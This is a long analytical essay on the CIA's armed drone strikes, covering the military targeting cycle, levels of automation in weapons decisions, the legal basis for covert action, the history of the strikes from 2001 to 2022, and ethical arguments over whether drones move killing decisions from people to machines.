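# Machine decision-making in military targeting and the CIA's armed drones

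## How a drone strike is decided, and how the CIA came to carry them out

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries missiles or bombs. People fly it and fire its weapons from a ground station that may be thousands of miles away. The United States began arming its Predator drones in 2001 and later added the larger Reaper. Both the US armed forces and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a civilian intelligence service, have killed people with these drones. The CIA carried out its strikes mostly in Pakistan and did not publicly acknowledge its role.

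Since about 2012, critics have argued that these strikes begin to move the decision to kill from people to machines. Some reply that people decide every strike, and others that machines take over much earlier in the process, when software sorts data and proposes names. The dispute is about who or what decides when a drone kills someone. The answer depends on which step of the strike one means, because each step involves different people and devices.

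### From finding a target to assessing the damage

The CIA keeps its own procedure secret. The nearest public guide is military doctrine, which covers the same aircraft but a different chain of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual for all the US services, sets out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* goes through the same six and gives their colloquial name, the "kill chain". Together they make up the targeting cycle in the narrow sense. (The Joint Chiefs also use that phrase for a longer planning loop, which starts from a commander's objectives and contains the six steps in its execution phase.)

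Suppose a Reaper is circling over a mountain district. Its crew, a pilot and a sensor operator who works the camera, see a pickup truck leave a walled compound.

**Find.** Before the truck appeared, commanders had set priorities and analysts had marked the areas worth watching. The Air Force tells commanders not to send out a sensor without some idea of what it may collect. An autopilot holds the aircraft on its orbit while the sensors relay what they pick up. People then classify what the sensors detected. The truck may be a possible target that calls for quick action, or one that can wait for ordinary planning. If it is not a target, staff discard the detection or put the truck on the no-strike list. If they cannot tell, they keep looking.

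The **fix** step requires an exact position and a "positive identification", which can be based on what an observer sees, electronic signals or other physical measurements. Both manuals describe this step as the correlation and fusion of data. An analyst might correlate the data by comparing the video with a photograph, or software might do it by matching a telephone's signal to a place. The wording allows either, and much of the later argument about machines concerns this step.

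**Track.** The crew have to keep the camera on the truck. Software can help keep a moving vehicle in the frame, with the operator correcting it. If the crew lose the truck behind a ridge, they have to fix its position again and perhaps find it again. Analysts can also play the recording backwards to see where a vehicle came from, which the Air Force found especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan.

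The decision is formally made in the **target** step. Staff check the truck against the commander's criteria, the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when forces may fire) and the no-strike list. They use software to help estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, then match a weapon to the task, draw up options and recommend one. Someone with authority approves or rejects it, but who that is varies. The Air Force wants the command post with the best information to have this authority, and lets commanders delegate it downwards, but certain sensitive targets can require approval from above the commander of the whole joint force. For missions planned in advance, the weapon's operator normally has the authority to fire.

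**Engage.** The crew must receive and understand the order. They confirm that the target is hostile, the pilot fires, and the sensor operator holds a laser spot on the truck. The missile steers towards the spot. Identification continues during the attack in case a change on the ground, such as a child on the road, means it should stop.

**Assess.** Staff make a first estimate of the damage using footage from the cameras that followed the truck. The Joint Chiefs generally do not want a second attack recommended based on this estimate, though a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

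On a real mission the steps overlap. If the aircraft that spots the truck also carries the missile, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the Air Force notes that targeting and engaging may then follow without a lengthy process of coordination and approval. The Joint Chiefs observe that a single aircraft of this type may be able to carry out the whole sequence, so nobody has to summon a second aircraft or hand over the target. The sequence may have to fit into minutes. The Air Force acknowledges that with less time to plan, staff give less thought to matters such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, which can raise the risk of harm to bystanders. Arming the drone therefore leaves people with less time and fewer colleagues involved when they decide, but it does not transfer any of their decisions to software.

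### What a machine can take over

The strike on the truck involved an autopilot, a laser-guided missile and an officer's approval, so the single word "automated" is too coarse to describe it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper on automation in general, separates four functions that designers can automate independently: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. In the truck strike, sensors do most of the gathering, and people and machines share the analysis. People choose what to do, then a pilot fires the missile, which steers itself to the laser spot.

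Each function can be automated to different degrees. For choosing, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. The middle of the scale matters most for weapons. At level five, the computer suggests one course of action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If a distracted officer doesn't respond, the attack therefore goes ahead at level six but not at level five. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to search for targets and now reviews suggestions has a different job, even if the job title is the same.

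A decision has passed to a machine when the machine, in practice, settles a question that a person used to settle. The person still decides only if she has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer. If an officer receives a name and a map reference from a computer, has twenty seconds to respond, and cannot see the evidence behind the name, her approval is recorded but she has not made the decision. She would be making it if she had an hour, the underlying video, and superiors who would accept a refusal.

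The test concerns what the person could have done, so an officer who approves every recommendation may still be deciding, if the recommendations are good and she really examines them. A high approval rate is a reason to look closer but proves little by itself. Failing the test also does not show that a machine decided. A pilot who fires on a lawful order may have very little freedom to reach another answer, but the commander who gave the order settled the question, as commanders have long done. To show that a decision has passed to a machine, one has to trace it back to the point where it was settled and find that software settled it.

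Three kinds of system often get confused in this debate:

- A *remotely piloted drone* is an aircraft whose crew sit elsewhere. As Anews, a Turkish news outlet, explained in a report on weapons talks in Geneva, such a drone may leave decisions about targets and force entirely to its human operator. The CIA's Predators and Reapers are of this kind.
- A *decision-support system* is software that sorts data and proposes or ranks options, and leaves formal approval to a person. It need not fly or fire anything. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues it automates analysis and reaches some way into choosing.
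- An *autonomous weapon*, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who switches it on may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. It need not use artificial intelligence, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target can be enough.

One strike can involve both a decision-support system and a remotely piloted drone. The software may have suggested the driver of the truck as a target days before the drone took off to look for him. An observer in the control room would see people making all the visible choices and might not realize that software had already narrowed the options. Someone who sees an aircraft with no pilot on board might make the opposite mistake and conclude that nobody was in charge of it.

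### The CIA's strikes, 2001 to 2022

The CIA began flying surveillance drones over Afghanistan in 2000. On 17 September 2001, six days after al-Qaeda's 9/11 attacks, President George W. Bush issued a secret finding that authorised the agency to capture or kill leaders of al-Qaeda and other terrorist organisations anywhere in the world, according to an essay in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East.

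A finding is the document by which a president authorises covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government's role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. The president must determine in writing that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a US statute. The president must report it to Congress, though in exceptional cases only to a few leaders. The definition excludes traditional military activities, so an ordinary Air Force strike in a war needs no finding.

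"Covert" is narrower than "secret". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) draws on military doctrine to distinguish clandestine operations, which conceal the activity, from covert operations, which conceal the sponsor's identity. People nearby hear a missile strike on a village, so it cannot stay clandestine for long, but it can stay covert for years if the government responsible declines to say that it fired.

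The law also allows crews drawn from more than one agency. A finding must name every agency that takes a significant part, and staff from outside the CIA must follow either the CIA's policies or their own agency's written policies. In Pakistan, Air Force personnel operated the aircraft while the CIA's paramilitary arm, the Special Activities Division, held operational control. A "CIA drone strike" is therefore a strike under the CIA's authority, though an airman may well have fired the weapon.

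Sources differ on when the armed flights began. An essay in Jadaliyya dates them to 18 September 2001, when a Predator took off from Uzbekistan to look for Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in Afghanistan. In other accounts, that flight carried no missiles and the first armed mission was on 7 October, the day the American bombing campaign began. The essay dates the CIA's first targeted killing by drone to February 2002, also in Afghanistan. The CIA did not know who the people in the targeted group were. Somebody thought one of them, a tall man, might be bin Laden, but he was not.

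On 3 November 2002 the CIA carried out its first drone strike outside Afghanistan. A Predator from a base in Djibouti fired a Hellfire missile at a car in a remote part of Yemen and killed Qa'id Salim Sinan al-Harithi, whom US officials linked to the bombing of the warship USS Cole in 2000. The strike also killed Kamal Darwish, an American citizen who was not the target. Officials argued that nobody could have arrested al-Harithi. The United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions called the strike a clear case of extrajudicial killing.

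For several years afterwards the United States preferred to capture suspects, because it wanted to interrogate them. The essay in Jadaliyya dates the shift to 2006, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that a basic protection of the Geneva Conventions covered all wartime prisoners in American hands. Ordering abusive interrogation became legally risky, and holding prisoners became a political burden. Drone strikes rose by 94 percent in 2008. That year Bush also authorised the first signature strikes in Pakistan, attacks on people whose names the CIA did not know. If the essay is right, a good part of the growth in drone killing came from the legal and political problems of holding and interrogating prisoners, and the availability of drones explains only how the government could respond to them.

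The campaign in Pakistan was the largest, with 430 confirmed strikes between 18 June 2004 and 4 July 2018, most of them in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. Pakistani governments protested publicly, although several of the country's leaders privately gave permission. Pervez Musharraf, president when the strikes began, later said he had agreed only on a few occasions. In early 2011, according to unnamed US officials, the Americans were faxing Pakistan's main intelligence service the dates and general areas of coming operations, and the service would acknowledge receipt without approving anything.

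Most of the growth came under President Barack Obama. Agerholm (2017), in *Donald Trump gives CIA power to carry out its own drone strikes*, cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 57 strikes under Bush and 563 under Obama in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Both the military and the CIA carried out these strikes, largely with drones. Obama's administration also moved to divide the targeting cycle between the two organisations. Under this policy, as Agerholm describes it, the CIA could find a suspect but the military would carry out the strike. The division was incomplete, since strikes under CIA control continued in Pakistan during Obama's presidency.

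Donald Trump restored the CIA's authority to carry out drone strikes soon after he took office in January 2017. Unnamed officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency used that authority in February to kill Abu al-Khayr al-Masri, a senior al-Qaeda figure, in Syria. Christopher Anders of the American Civil Liberties Union accepted that the CIA might help to locate a target but wanted the order to strike to come through the military chain of command. His objection did not concern decisions made by machines.

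On 31 July 2022 a drone fired two missiles at a house in Kabul and killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, who had led al-Qaeda since bin Laden's death in 2011. American newspapers attributed the strike to the CIA. President Joe Biden announced the strike on television the next day and said he had ordered it, but did not name the agency that carried it out.

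## The view that robots change who fights

Most critics of the CIA's drone strikes say that the missiles killed bystanders, that the strikes broke international law, or that they drove local people towards the militants. Caroline Kennedy, a professor of war studies at the University of Hull, and Nicholas Rengger objected to the drones themselves. In the Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012), they wrote that the heart of the problem with drones lies in "the simple fact of what they are", however calamitous the results of the strikes might be. If they are right, more accurate missiles and stricter rules would not solve the main problem.

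### From a new weapon to a new agent

P. W. Singer, an American writer on war, argues in *Wired for War* (2009) that putting uncrewed systems on the battlefield "transforms the very agent of war, rather than just its capabilities". In a talk on the book that February, he compared robots with the machine gun and the atomic bomb. Earlier inventions like these let armies shoot further or faster, or with a bigger explosion. Robots do this too, he said, but they also break a human monopoly on fighting wars that has lasted 5,000 years. By the time of his talk, US forces already had 5,300 drones and 12,000 ground robots, up from a handful of drones and no ground robots when they went into Iraq.

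Kennedy and Rengger base a moral argument on this view. They first grant that drones keep soldiers out of danger, can gather intelligence without risking an informant, and are fairly cheap, with a Predator costing about $4.5 million. They then review the familiar complaints, including civilian deaths (more than 800, by the figures they use), local anger, and the legality of strikes in countries where the United States is not officially at war. After that, they turn to what they call the issue of agency.

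Kennedy and Rengger's next premise is that the ethics of war depends on human beings doing the fighting. They illustrate it with an old dispute about how far an army may protect its own soldiers at the expense of civilians, which came up over NATO's bombing in Kosovo in 1999 and Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. A pilot who flies low can see better what he is about to hit, but he is easier to shoot down. Some people think he should accept the extra danger for the sake of the civilians below, and others think his commander owes more to him than to them. Both groups are weighing some human lives against others. Kennedy and Rengger say that if one side in a war has no human beings fighting, nobody can think properly about the question any longer.

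Kennedy and Rengger conclude that drones remove the restraints on war. They admit that these restraints are flimsy and that armies constantly override them. But they argue that the restraints exist because war is fought between human beings, so a technology that takes the human beings out removes them "not just contingently but necessarily". When one ant colony destroys another, they argue, it is not war, because ants do not think, feel or form concepts. They fear that widespread use of drones would make our whole understanding of war incoherent.

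The word "necessarily" makes this a claim about a difference in kind. If the local government agreed to a strike, every lawyer approved it, and it killed one guilty man and left nobody angrier than before, the familiar complaints would not apply. Kennedy and Rengger's objection would still apply in full, because it does not depend on how well the strike went. A rifle with a longer range puts more distance between killer and killed, and people can argue about how much distance is too much. On Kennedy and Rengger's view, a drone changes who is doing the killing, which is different from adding more distance.

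The CIA's strikes suited this argument. Kennedy and Rengger date the use of drones in combat to President Bush's secret authorisation of the agency, and they describe President Obama drawing up a list of people to kill, often while they were doing nothing connected with military operations. Such a campaign differs greatly from the usual picture of war. One side has no troops on the ground, the other may not be fighting when the missile arrives, and the organisation in charge is a civilian one that does not admit its part. An observer could easily conclude that the human participants have gone.

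But the example also counts against their view, because a president who goes through a list of names is a human being deciding whom to kill, and he is doing it more personally than a commander who orders an attack on an enemy division. The essay takes its title from an unfinished novel by Jack London about a society that kills only people who deserve to die, until its founder begins to see its high principles as one more excuse for killing. London's society is disturbing because it assassinates people, and it does so without robots, as a government also could.

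### Honour and shared risk

Kennedy and Rengger cite Christopher Coker, a British scholar of war, in support. By their account, Coker thinks the traits that have distinguished warriors across centuries and cultures are slowly disappearing. He holds that one cannot separate the warrior from "the warrior's honour", a phrase he borrows from the writer Michael Ignatieff. Honour in turn depends on being able to look an enemy in the face, and Kennedy and Rengger add that drones have no faces.

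Complaints of this sort are much older than drones. Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, cites the historian Victor Davis Hanson on the Greek warriors who despised the archers and javelin throwers of the Persian armies as unheroic. Michael Boyle, in *The legal and ethical implications of drone warfare*, points out that cruise missiles and nuclear weapons ended direct confrontation decades before the Predator. The facelessness is also mostly one-sided, since a man in a village cannot see the pilot, who may have watched him for days. Boyle finds some evidence that distance makes crews callous, and some that watching people for long periods gives crews a surprising sense of intimacy with those they may kill.

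So Coker may be right that something has been lost, at least for people who value honour as a military ideal. But much of it was already lost when the bow and the missile arrived. We can also infer little from this loss about who chooses the targets, because a person without honour can still choose them.

Paul Kahn, an American legal scholar, had made a more exact argument ten years earlier, when armed drones were still a novelty. Kahn, in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), holds that a war in which only one side runs any risk strains the traditional justification for killing in combat. The question behind it is why a soldier who kills an enemy soldier is not a murderer. Kaempf sets out the reasoning step by step:

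1. The enemy soldier's guilt cannot be the answer. He is fighting because his government told him to, and the just war tradition treats him as morally innocent of the war itself. The philosopher Michael Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers.
2. What remains is self-defence. Each soldier may kill the other because each is a danger to the other. This also explains why neither may deliberately kill civilians, who are unarmed and endanger nobody.
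3. The permission therefore rests on mutual risk. If one side can kill without any danger of being killed, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves, and the permission lapses.

Kahn concludes that force without shared risk has to become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions. Simpson (2015), a philosopher who applies the argument to technologically enhanced soldiers, writes that when an "Underdog" poses no threat to a "Superpower", the Superpower's soldiers lose the standard justification for killing and have to treat their opponents much as police officers treat suspects.

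A police officer may not shoot someone for belonging to the other side. She needs evidence about that particular person, and she should make an arrest if she can. American officials came close to this reasoning in 2002, when they defended the killing of al-Harithi in Yemen by saying that nobody could have arrested him. A personality strike, which targets a named individual based on evidence about him, might meet the police standard. It is much harder to see how a signature strike could, because the CIA does not know the names of the people it is attacking.

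Kahn's premise is open to doubt. The usual reading of the law of war lets a soldier kill an enemy soldier who is no danger to anyone at that moment, such as one who is asleep or swimming in a lake. (Kennedy and Rengger write as if soldiers on leave with their families could not be attacked, which is stricter than the usual reading.) Kaempf answers that perfect symmetry has hardly ever existed, since every army tries to be safer than its enemy, and that what matters is whether the two sides endanger each other in the war as a whole.

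A harder objection is that danger does not create the permission to kill at all. If a robber attacks you without excuse and you fight back so fiercely that his life is in danger, hardly anyone thinks he gains a right to kill you. It is not obvious why mutual danger should permit killing between soldiers if it does not permit it here, and some philosophers reject the moral equality of soldiers for this reason. Danger to the killer also seems unnecessary. A police marksman who shoots a man about to kill a hostage is defending someone else, and we do not think his justification is weaker if he is safe on a rooftop. The US government could make the same argument for a strike on a man planning to bomb an airliner, if it has good evidence of the plan.

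That reply doesn't refute Kahn, because the police also defend others, and Kahn's point was that force used without risk must meet police standards. His argument is therefore still a reason to demand better evidence about each person killed. But it doesn't support the claim that the agent of war has changed, because Kahn is concerned with who can be hurt. The problem he describes can arise even when humans make every decision. In the Kosovo war of 1999, which Kaempf describes as the first American war without a single combat casualty, pilots sat in their aircraft and released the bombs themselves. Sara Kendall, a legal scholar at the University of Kent, traces the imbalance of risk further back, to the first bombing from aeroplanes. Conversely, an army that sent autonomous weapons into battle beside infantry who were dying in large numbers would meet Kahn's condition of shared risk, but Kennedy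 and Rengger would still object to the machines.

### Absent from the aircraft, absent from the decision

Where a weapon's crew sits does not determine whether a person decides to fire it. The Predators and Reapers of 2012 had nobody aboard, but people still approved the targets and fired the missiles. A weapon can also fire without anyone choosing to fire it, even with people all around it. Singer mentions an anti-aircraft cannon in South Africa that fired in a circle after what was described as a software glitch and killed nine soldiers.

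Kennedy and Rengger's conclusion requires people to be absent from the decision, but the drones they were writing about show only that people were absent from the aircraft. In three places, the argument infers the first kind of absence from the second.

It does so first in the sentence they take from Singer. An agent, in the sense that matters to ethics, is someone who acts for reasons and to whom the act can be attributed. A Predator is not an agent in this sense, and the examples in Singer's talk do not suggest that it is. He describes a bomb-disposal robot blown up in Iraq, whose commander was glad that he did not have to write to its mother. The robot had taken on a danger that a soldier would otherwise have faced. He also describes the "cubicle warrior", a pilot in Nevada who directs strikes for twelve hours and then drives home to talk to his children about their homework. This changes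 a soldier's experience of war, perhaps profoundly, but in both examples the agent is still a person. Singer said that armed autonomous systems had not yet arrived, though he knew of four Pentagon research projects on aspects of them and was sure that they were coming.

The slide happens again when Kennedy and Rengger discuss the difference between a soldier who is fighting and one who is not, and write that "Drones (and their programmers) cannot make such fine distinctions". In 2012 analysts, crews and commanders had to make that distinction, not drones or their programmers. They may have made it badly, and the programme's secrecy made that hard to check, but any fault was theirs and belongs with the complaints about how people used drones.

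The third place is the essay's discussion of future drones. Kennedy and Rengger say that the drones of their day already raise the issue and that it will become "more pressing still" with the next generation, which will be completely autonomous "if reports are to be believed". This makes the next generation sound like a continuation of the current one. But if human and non-human agents of war differ in kind, the difference is between a machine that a person aims and fires and a machine that selects its own targets. The Predator, like the crewed bomber, is the first kind of machine.

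Their supporting examples look different once the crew is considered. In the dispute over Kosovo, for example, the moral question is easier to answer for drones, because the crew's safety doesn't have to be weighed against the lives of the civilians below. A commander can no longer cite his pilots' safety as a reason to fire early or from too far away. He can tell the crew to wait, which risks only the aircraft. Whether commanders behaved this way is a separate question, but people are able to reason about it.

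Kennedy and Rengger cite "bug splat", a slang term for people killed in drone strikes, as evidence that the strikes dehumanise their victims. It probably is. But people use such words to make killing easier on themselves, which a machine would not need to do, so the slang also suggests that humans were still doing the killing and knew it.

The comparison with ants does not help much either. Fighting between machines with no human purposes behind them might well be no more a war than a battle between ant colonies, but no CIA drone came close to that. The crew, the commander and the man on the ground all think, feel and have some idea of what a war is. Even a fully autonomous weapon would have people who built it and switched it on, and in most cases people as its targets.

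### What remains of the claim

Kennedy and Rengger set out to show that something was wrong with drones whatever they led to. Their essay could also be read as a warning, since they ask, "at the very least", for an awareness of "the path we are starting down". A link between remote control and autonomy is plausible. A remote crew reaches its aircraft through a radio link, which is subject to delay and which an enemy can jam, so an air force has a standing reason to let the aircraft do more by itself than it would with a pilot in the cockpit. With nobody aboard, it also has one less person whose safety depends on the software. The worry is reasonable, but it does not show that drones were wrong regardless of what followed. As a prediction, it also needs evidence that the path was in fact taken, and the existence of remotely flown aircraft is not such evidence.

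The claim can also be defended if it is limited to fully autonomous weapons. With such a weapon, no human sees the particular person at the moment of attack and can hold back, so every attack lacks whatever restraint that ability provided, however well the weapon is designed. "Necessarily" is a fair word for the loss of this one source of restraint, though designers can build in others, such as limits on where and when the weapon may fire. The word does not fit the Predator, because its crew could see a child on the road and stop.

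A stronger version of this view applies even before machines make the decisions. *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz's article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings. He thought it then mattered little that the parts were made of flesh and blood. On this view, people can stop acting as responsible agents while still sitting in the control room. An analyst who passes on a telephone number without knowing why, a pilot who sees only the target he has been given, and an officer who has a few seconds to approve the strike may together kill a man although none of them was in a position to ask whether he should die.

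Put this way, Kennedy and Rengger's argument no longer treats the absence of a pilot on board as the absence of a person deciding whether to strike. The restraints they care about depend on someone in the process being able to recognise the target as a human being, consider the reasons for killing him, and refuse. When nobody can do that, those restraints are lost, and better aim would not restore them. This keeps their idea that agency matters independently of a strike's results, and it fits the earlier test of whether a person could have reached a different answer.

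This repair gives up the claim that the problem is inherent to drones. A bomber crew in 1944 with a map reference and an order may have been closer to cogs than a Predator crew that had watched one house for a week, and a conventional army can divide responsibility as finely as the CIA can. Even when a person is reduced to a cog, a superior rather than a machine may have made the decision. The problem depends on how an organisation arranges its people around the weapon, which cannot be inferred from the aircraft. Assessing the CIA's programme therefore requires finding out what its people knew about the man on the screen and what would have happened if one of them had refused.

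## The view that the drone is a tool and people decide

Many defenders of the CIA's strikes, and some of the agency's harshest critics, regard an armed drone as a tool, like a rifle or a bomber. They accept that it changed how the United States fights, but they say it took no decision away from people, because a person was present at every point where someone could have stopped a strike.

Many people take part in drone operations. Mary Ellen O'Connell's *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (2010) cites a former commander of drone operations at a Nevada air base, who estimated that "1000" people see the video. He mentioned pilots in trailers, intelligence analysts in Florida, people in Japan and the president. Most of those watching presumably have no say in whether to fire. The CIA's own chain of command is shorter. Philip Alston, the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions,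 pieced it together from press accounts in his *Study on targeted killings* (2010). Pilots near hidden airfields in Afghanistan and Pakistan handled take-off and landing, and the agency controlled the aircraft from its headquarters in Langley, Virginia. The head of its clandestine service, or his deputy, generally gave the final approval.

Kenneth Anderson writes in *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum* (2011) that the video feeds insiders call "Kill TV" let lawyers and targeting specialists with no part in an operation see what their colleagues were doing. Michael Scheuer, a former CIA officer quoted in *The Great Drone Debate*, complained that the department's lawyers were "very picky" about nominations and that the agency missed opportunities as a result.

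None of this comes from the official record of a strike. The commander asked O'Connell not to print his name, and Anderson, a law professor at American University, relied on informal conversations. Although O'Connell thinks the strikes in Pakistan were unlawful and Anderson broadly supports them, both describe an operation involving many people.

### Killing from far away before the drone

Weapons let people kill from a distance long before 2001, so if a remote crew means that nobody is deciding, the same was true of those earlier weapons. Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh hold that drones, like most weapons ever developed, let people kill from further away, according to Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012). The Brooklyn Rail (2016) makes the same comparison with aerial bombing and long-range missiles, and adds that knowing this history needn't make anyone less alarmed, but can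 clarify what to be alarmed about.

Anderson gives the most useful version of this argument. A missile may come from a drone, from a helicopter twenty miles away that the fighters on the ground cannot see, or from a warship hundreds of miles away, where sailors sit at a console inside the hull. The sailors are about as remote as a drone crew and face little more risk, yet Anderson says nobody accuses them of treating war as a video game.

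A drone crew can watch a building for hours and hold fire if a family arrives, whereas sailors who launch a cruise missile at it usually cannot see who walks in while the missile is in flight. The drone therefore leaves more of the decision with people than the cruise missile does, if the measure is how late they can still change their minds.

The comparison doesn't show that the older weapons were acceptable or that the drone added nothing new. Anderson himself thinks it did add something. Air power could already reach across borders, but in practice that meant using a great deal of explosive. Drones combined that reach with a small, fairly accurate weapon, which made attacking easier.

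### A duty to use drones

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces sometimes have a duty to use drones. He sees the drone as part of "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

The argument starts from what Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose that person to a risk of death, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Suppose a commander has good reason to destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town. He can send a pilot past anti-aircraft guns, or he can send a drone that will do the job equally well. He ought to send the drone, because if he sent the pilot and she died, her death would have served no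 purpose.

Strawser attaches conditions, and they carry much of the weight:

- The attack must be justified to begin with. A drone does not improve an unjust killing.
- The drone must be able to do the job without a significant loss of capability, and that includes telling fighters from civilians.
- Other things must be equal. If using drones made some further wrong more likely, one would have to weigh that against the pilot's safety.

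He kept his claim conditional when he wrote for a wider public. *Drone Use Is or at Least Can Be Moral* (First Things, 2012) quotes a *Guardian* article in which he said drones can be morally preferable "if they are capable of being more discriminate" than weapons that endanger their operators more.

Strawser's argument is hard to reject if its conditions are met. It is also a fair challenge to Kennedy and Rengger, who object to drones as such, because they would have to say whom the pilot's absence wrongs if the attack is justified. Paul Kahn could still reply that an attack without shared risk needs a different justification, but that would dispute Strawser's first condition, which the argument assumes.

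The principle applies more narrowly than the word "duty" suggests, because it compares two ways of carrying out the same attack. If the real alternative to a drone strike was no attack, there was no pilot to protect and the duty does not arise. Applying the principle to the CIA's campaign would also require showing that the strikes were justified, which the critics dispute. In the *Guardian* article, Strawser also claimed that the best evidence suggested drones were more precise and killed fewer bystanders, a claim that a reader quoted in a discussion on Crooked Timber's *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (2012). That claim depends on casualty records rather than on any principle about risk.

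The argument also does not support autonomous weapons. It is about protecting a person who is carrying out a justified act, and a pilot in Nevada is already safe, so taking the decision away from her would not make her any safer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended autonomous weapons, but on the ground that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

### Precision, and John Brennan's defence

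In the law of war, an attack discriminates if it is aimed at fighters and spares civilians. Anderson, who once helped lead the international campaign against landmines, believes that killing a chosen person with a drone discriminates much better than the alternatives. Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity* quotes his reasoning that better surveillance allows more precise targeting, which humanitarians had long asked weapons designers to provide.

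In the 2011 paper he calls this an "undefended assumption", says he has no firm evidence for it, and accepts that it could be wrong. His confidence came from talking to people in the security services, who knew more than outsiders but also had reasons to think well of their work.

The US government put the same case in public a year later. On 30 April 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in *The Efficacy and Ethics of U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy* that the United States killed specific members of al-Qaeda, sometimes with remotely piloted aircraft. WAMC's *John Brennan Delivers Speech On Drone Ethics* (2012), a radio transcript, calls this the first formal acknowledgement of the strikes. Brennan called them legal, ethical and wise. He said one could argue that no earlier weapon had let its users distinguish so well between a terrorist and the civilians around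 him. He added that a remote pilot, with better technology and no danger to himself, might even have a clearer picture of the scene than a pilot overhead.

Brennan described how officials decided whom to target. Counterterrorism officials could propose a name if they judged a suspect dangerous enough. Lawyers checked whether he was a lawful target, and the process ended if he was not. Officials then asked whether he posed a significant threat, for example by training for an attack, and whether capturing him was feasible. They questioned the intelligence and could send agencies back for more. Before a strike they needed "a high degree of confidence" that they had the right man, and the same confidence that no civilian would be hurt, except in the rarest circumstances. Brennan admitted that strikes had killed civilians, though he called this exceedingly rare.

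In Brennan's account, a person carries out every step, but he was defending his own work. He did not say where the strikes took place or how many people they had killed, so his listeners could not check whether the results matched the procedure. The ACLU's *Further Reflections About John Brennan's Targeted Killing Speech* (2012), a response from a civil liberties group, described the speech as important and as the fullest legal explanation so far, but as only slightly narrowing the gap between what the government admitted and what informed people already knew.

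A more basic problem with the precision claim is its choice of comparison. Brennan compared the drone with "massive ordnance" and large armies. Joshua Andresen, in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table*, argues that this comparison is false. Outside war zones, he says, the United States used drones in populated places where it could not have used any other weapon. He argues that without drones it would often not have attacked, so nearby civilians would not have been in danger from a US strike.

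Both claims can be true. A drone strike may endanger fewer civilians than a cruise missile strike, yet drones may endanger more civilians overall if they lead to more strikes. People are still the ones who decide to attack more often because attacking has become easier.

### Severe critics who share the premise

O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, argued that the strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2009 violated fundamental rules of international law. In her view, a state may use military force abroad only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and it may act in self-defence on another state's territory only if that state is responsible for a significant armed attack. She also held that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan before the spring of 2009, so everyone there was legally a civilian and only the rules for police applied. Those rules allow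 police to kill when it is immediately necessary to save a life, and a missile is far too heavy a weapon for police use.

O'Connell (2010), in *The International Law of Drones*, says the most salient legal fact about drones is what weapons they carry, not that they are unmanned. She thinks a drone on a battlefield is as lawful as any other launch system and may be more precise. Her objection to the CIA firing a missile at a house would have been the same if the missile had come from a piloted jet.

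Alston similarly wrote that a missile fired from a drone is no different in law from a soldier's gun or a helicopter that fires missiles, and that what matters is whether each use complies with the law. He worried more that policymakers who can kill without risk to their own side will be tempted to stretch the rules on who may be killed. He also doubted claims of precision, since a strike is only as accurate as the intelligence behind it. In Afghanistan he had found that even troops on the ground often knew too little about local customs to understand what they saw, and a team thousands of miles away might do worse.

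O'Connell and Alston disagree about whether CIA officers may lawfully fight. O'Connell argues that only members of regular armed forces, which CIA officers are not, may lawfully fight in an armed conflict. Alston thinks the law of war does not forbid civilians to fight, but that they lose its protection if they do. In his view, CIA officers who fight therefore become lawful targets, and any country where they kill could prosecute them for murder. Both worry that the agency's staff are poorly prepared to apply the law of war. O'Connell's evidence suggests the problem extended beyond the CIA, because the former drone commander she interviewed told her he had not had a single day's training in that law during 17 years of active duty.

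Alston and O'Connell both wanted changes in law and policy. Alston asked governments to publish their legal reasons, their safeguards and the number of civilians killed. O'Connell told the Los Angeles Times in *In legal battle against drone strikes, she's on the front lines* (2012) that Americans would not accept a world in which Russia, China or Iran claimed the same authority to kill. Brennan had conceded a similar point when he said the United States was setting precedents that less scrupulous countries might follow.

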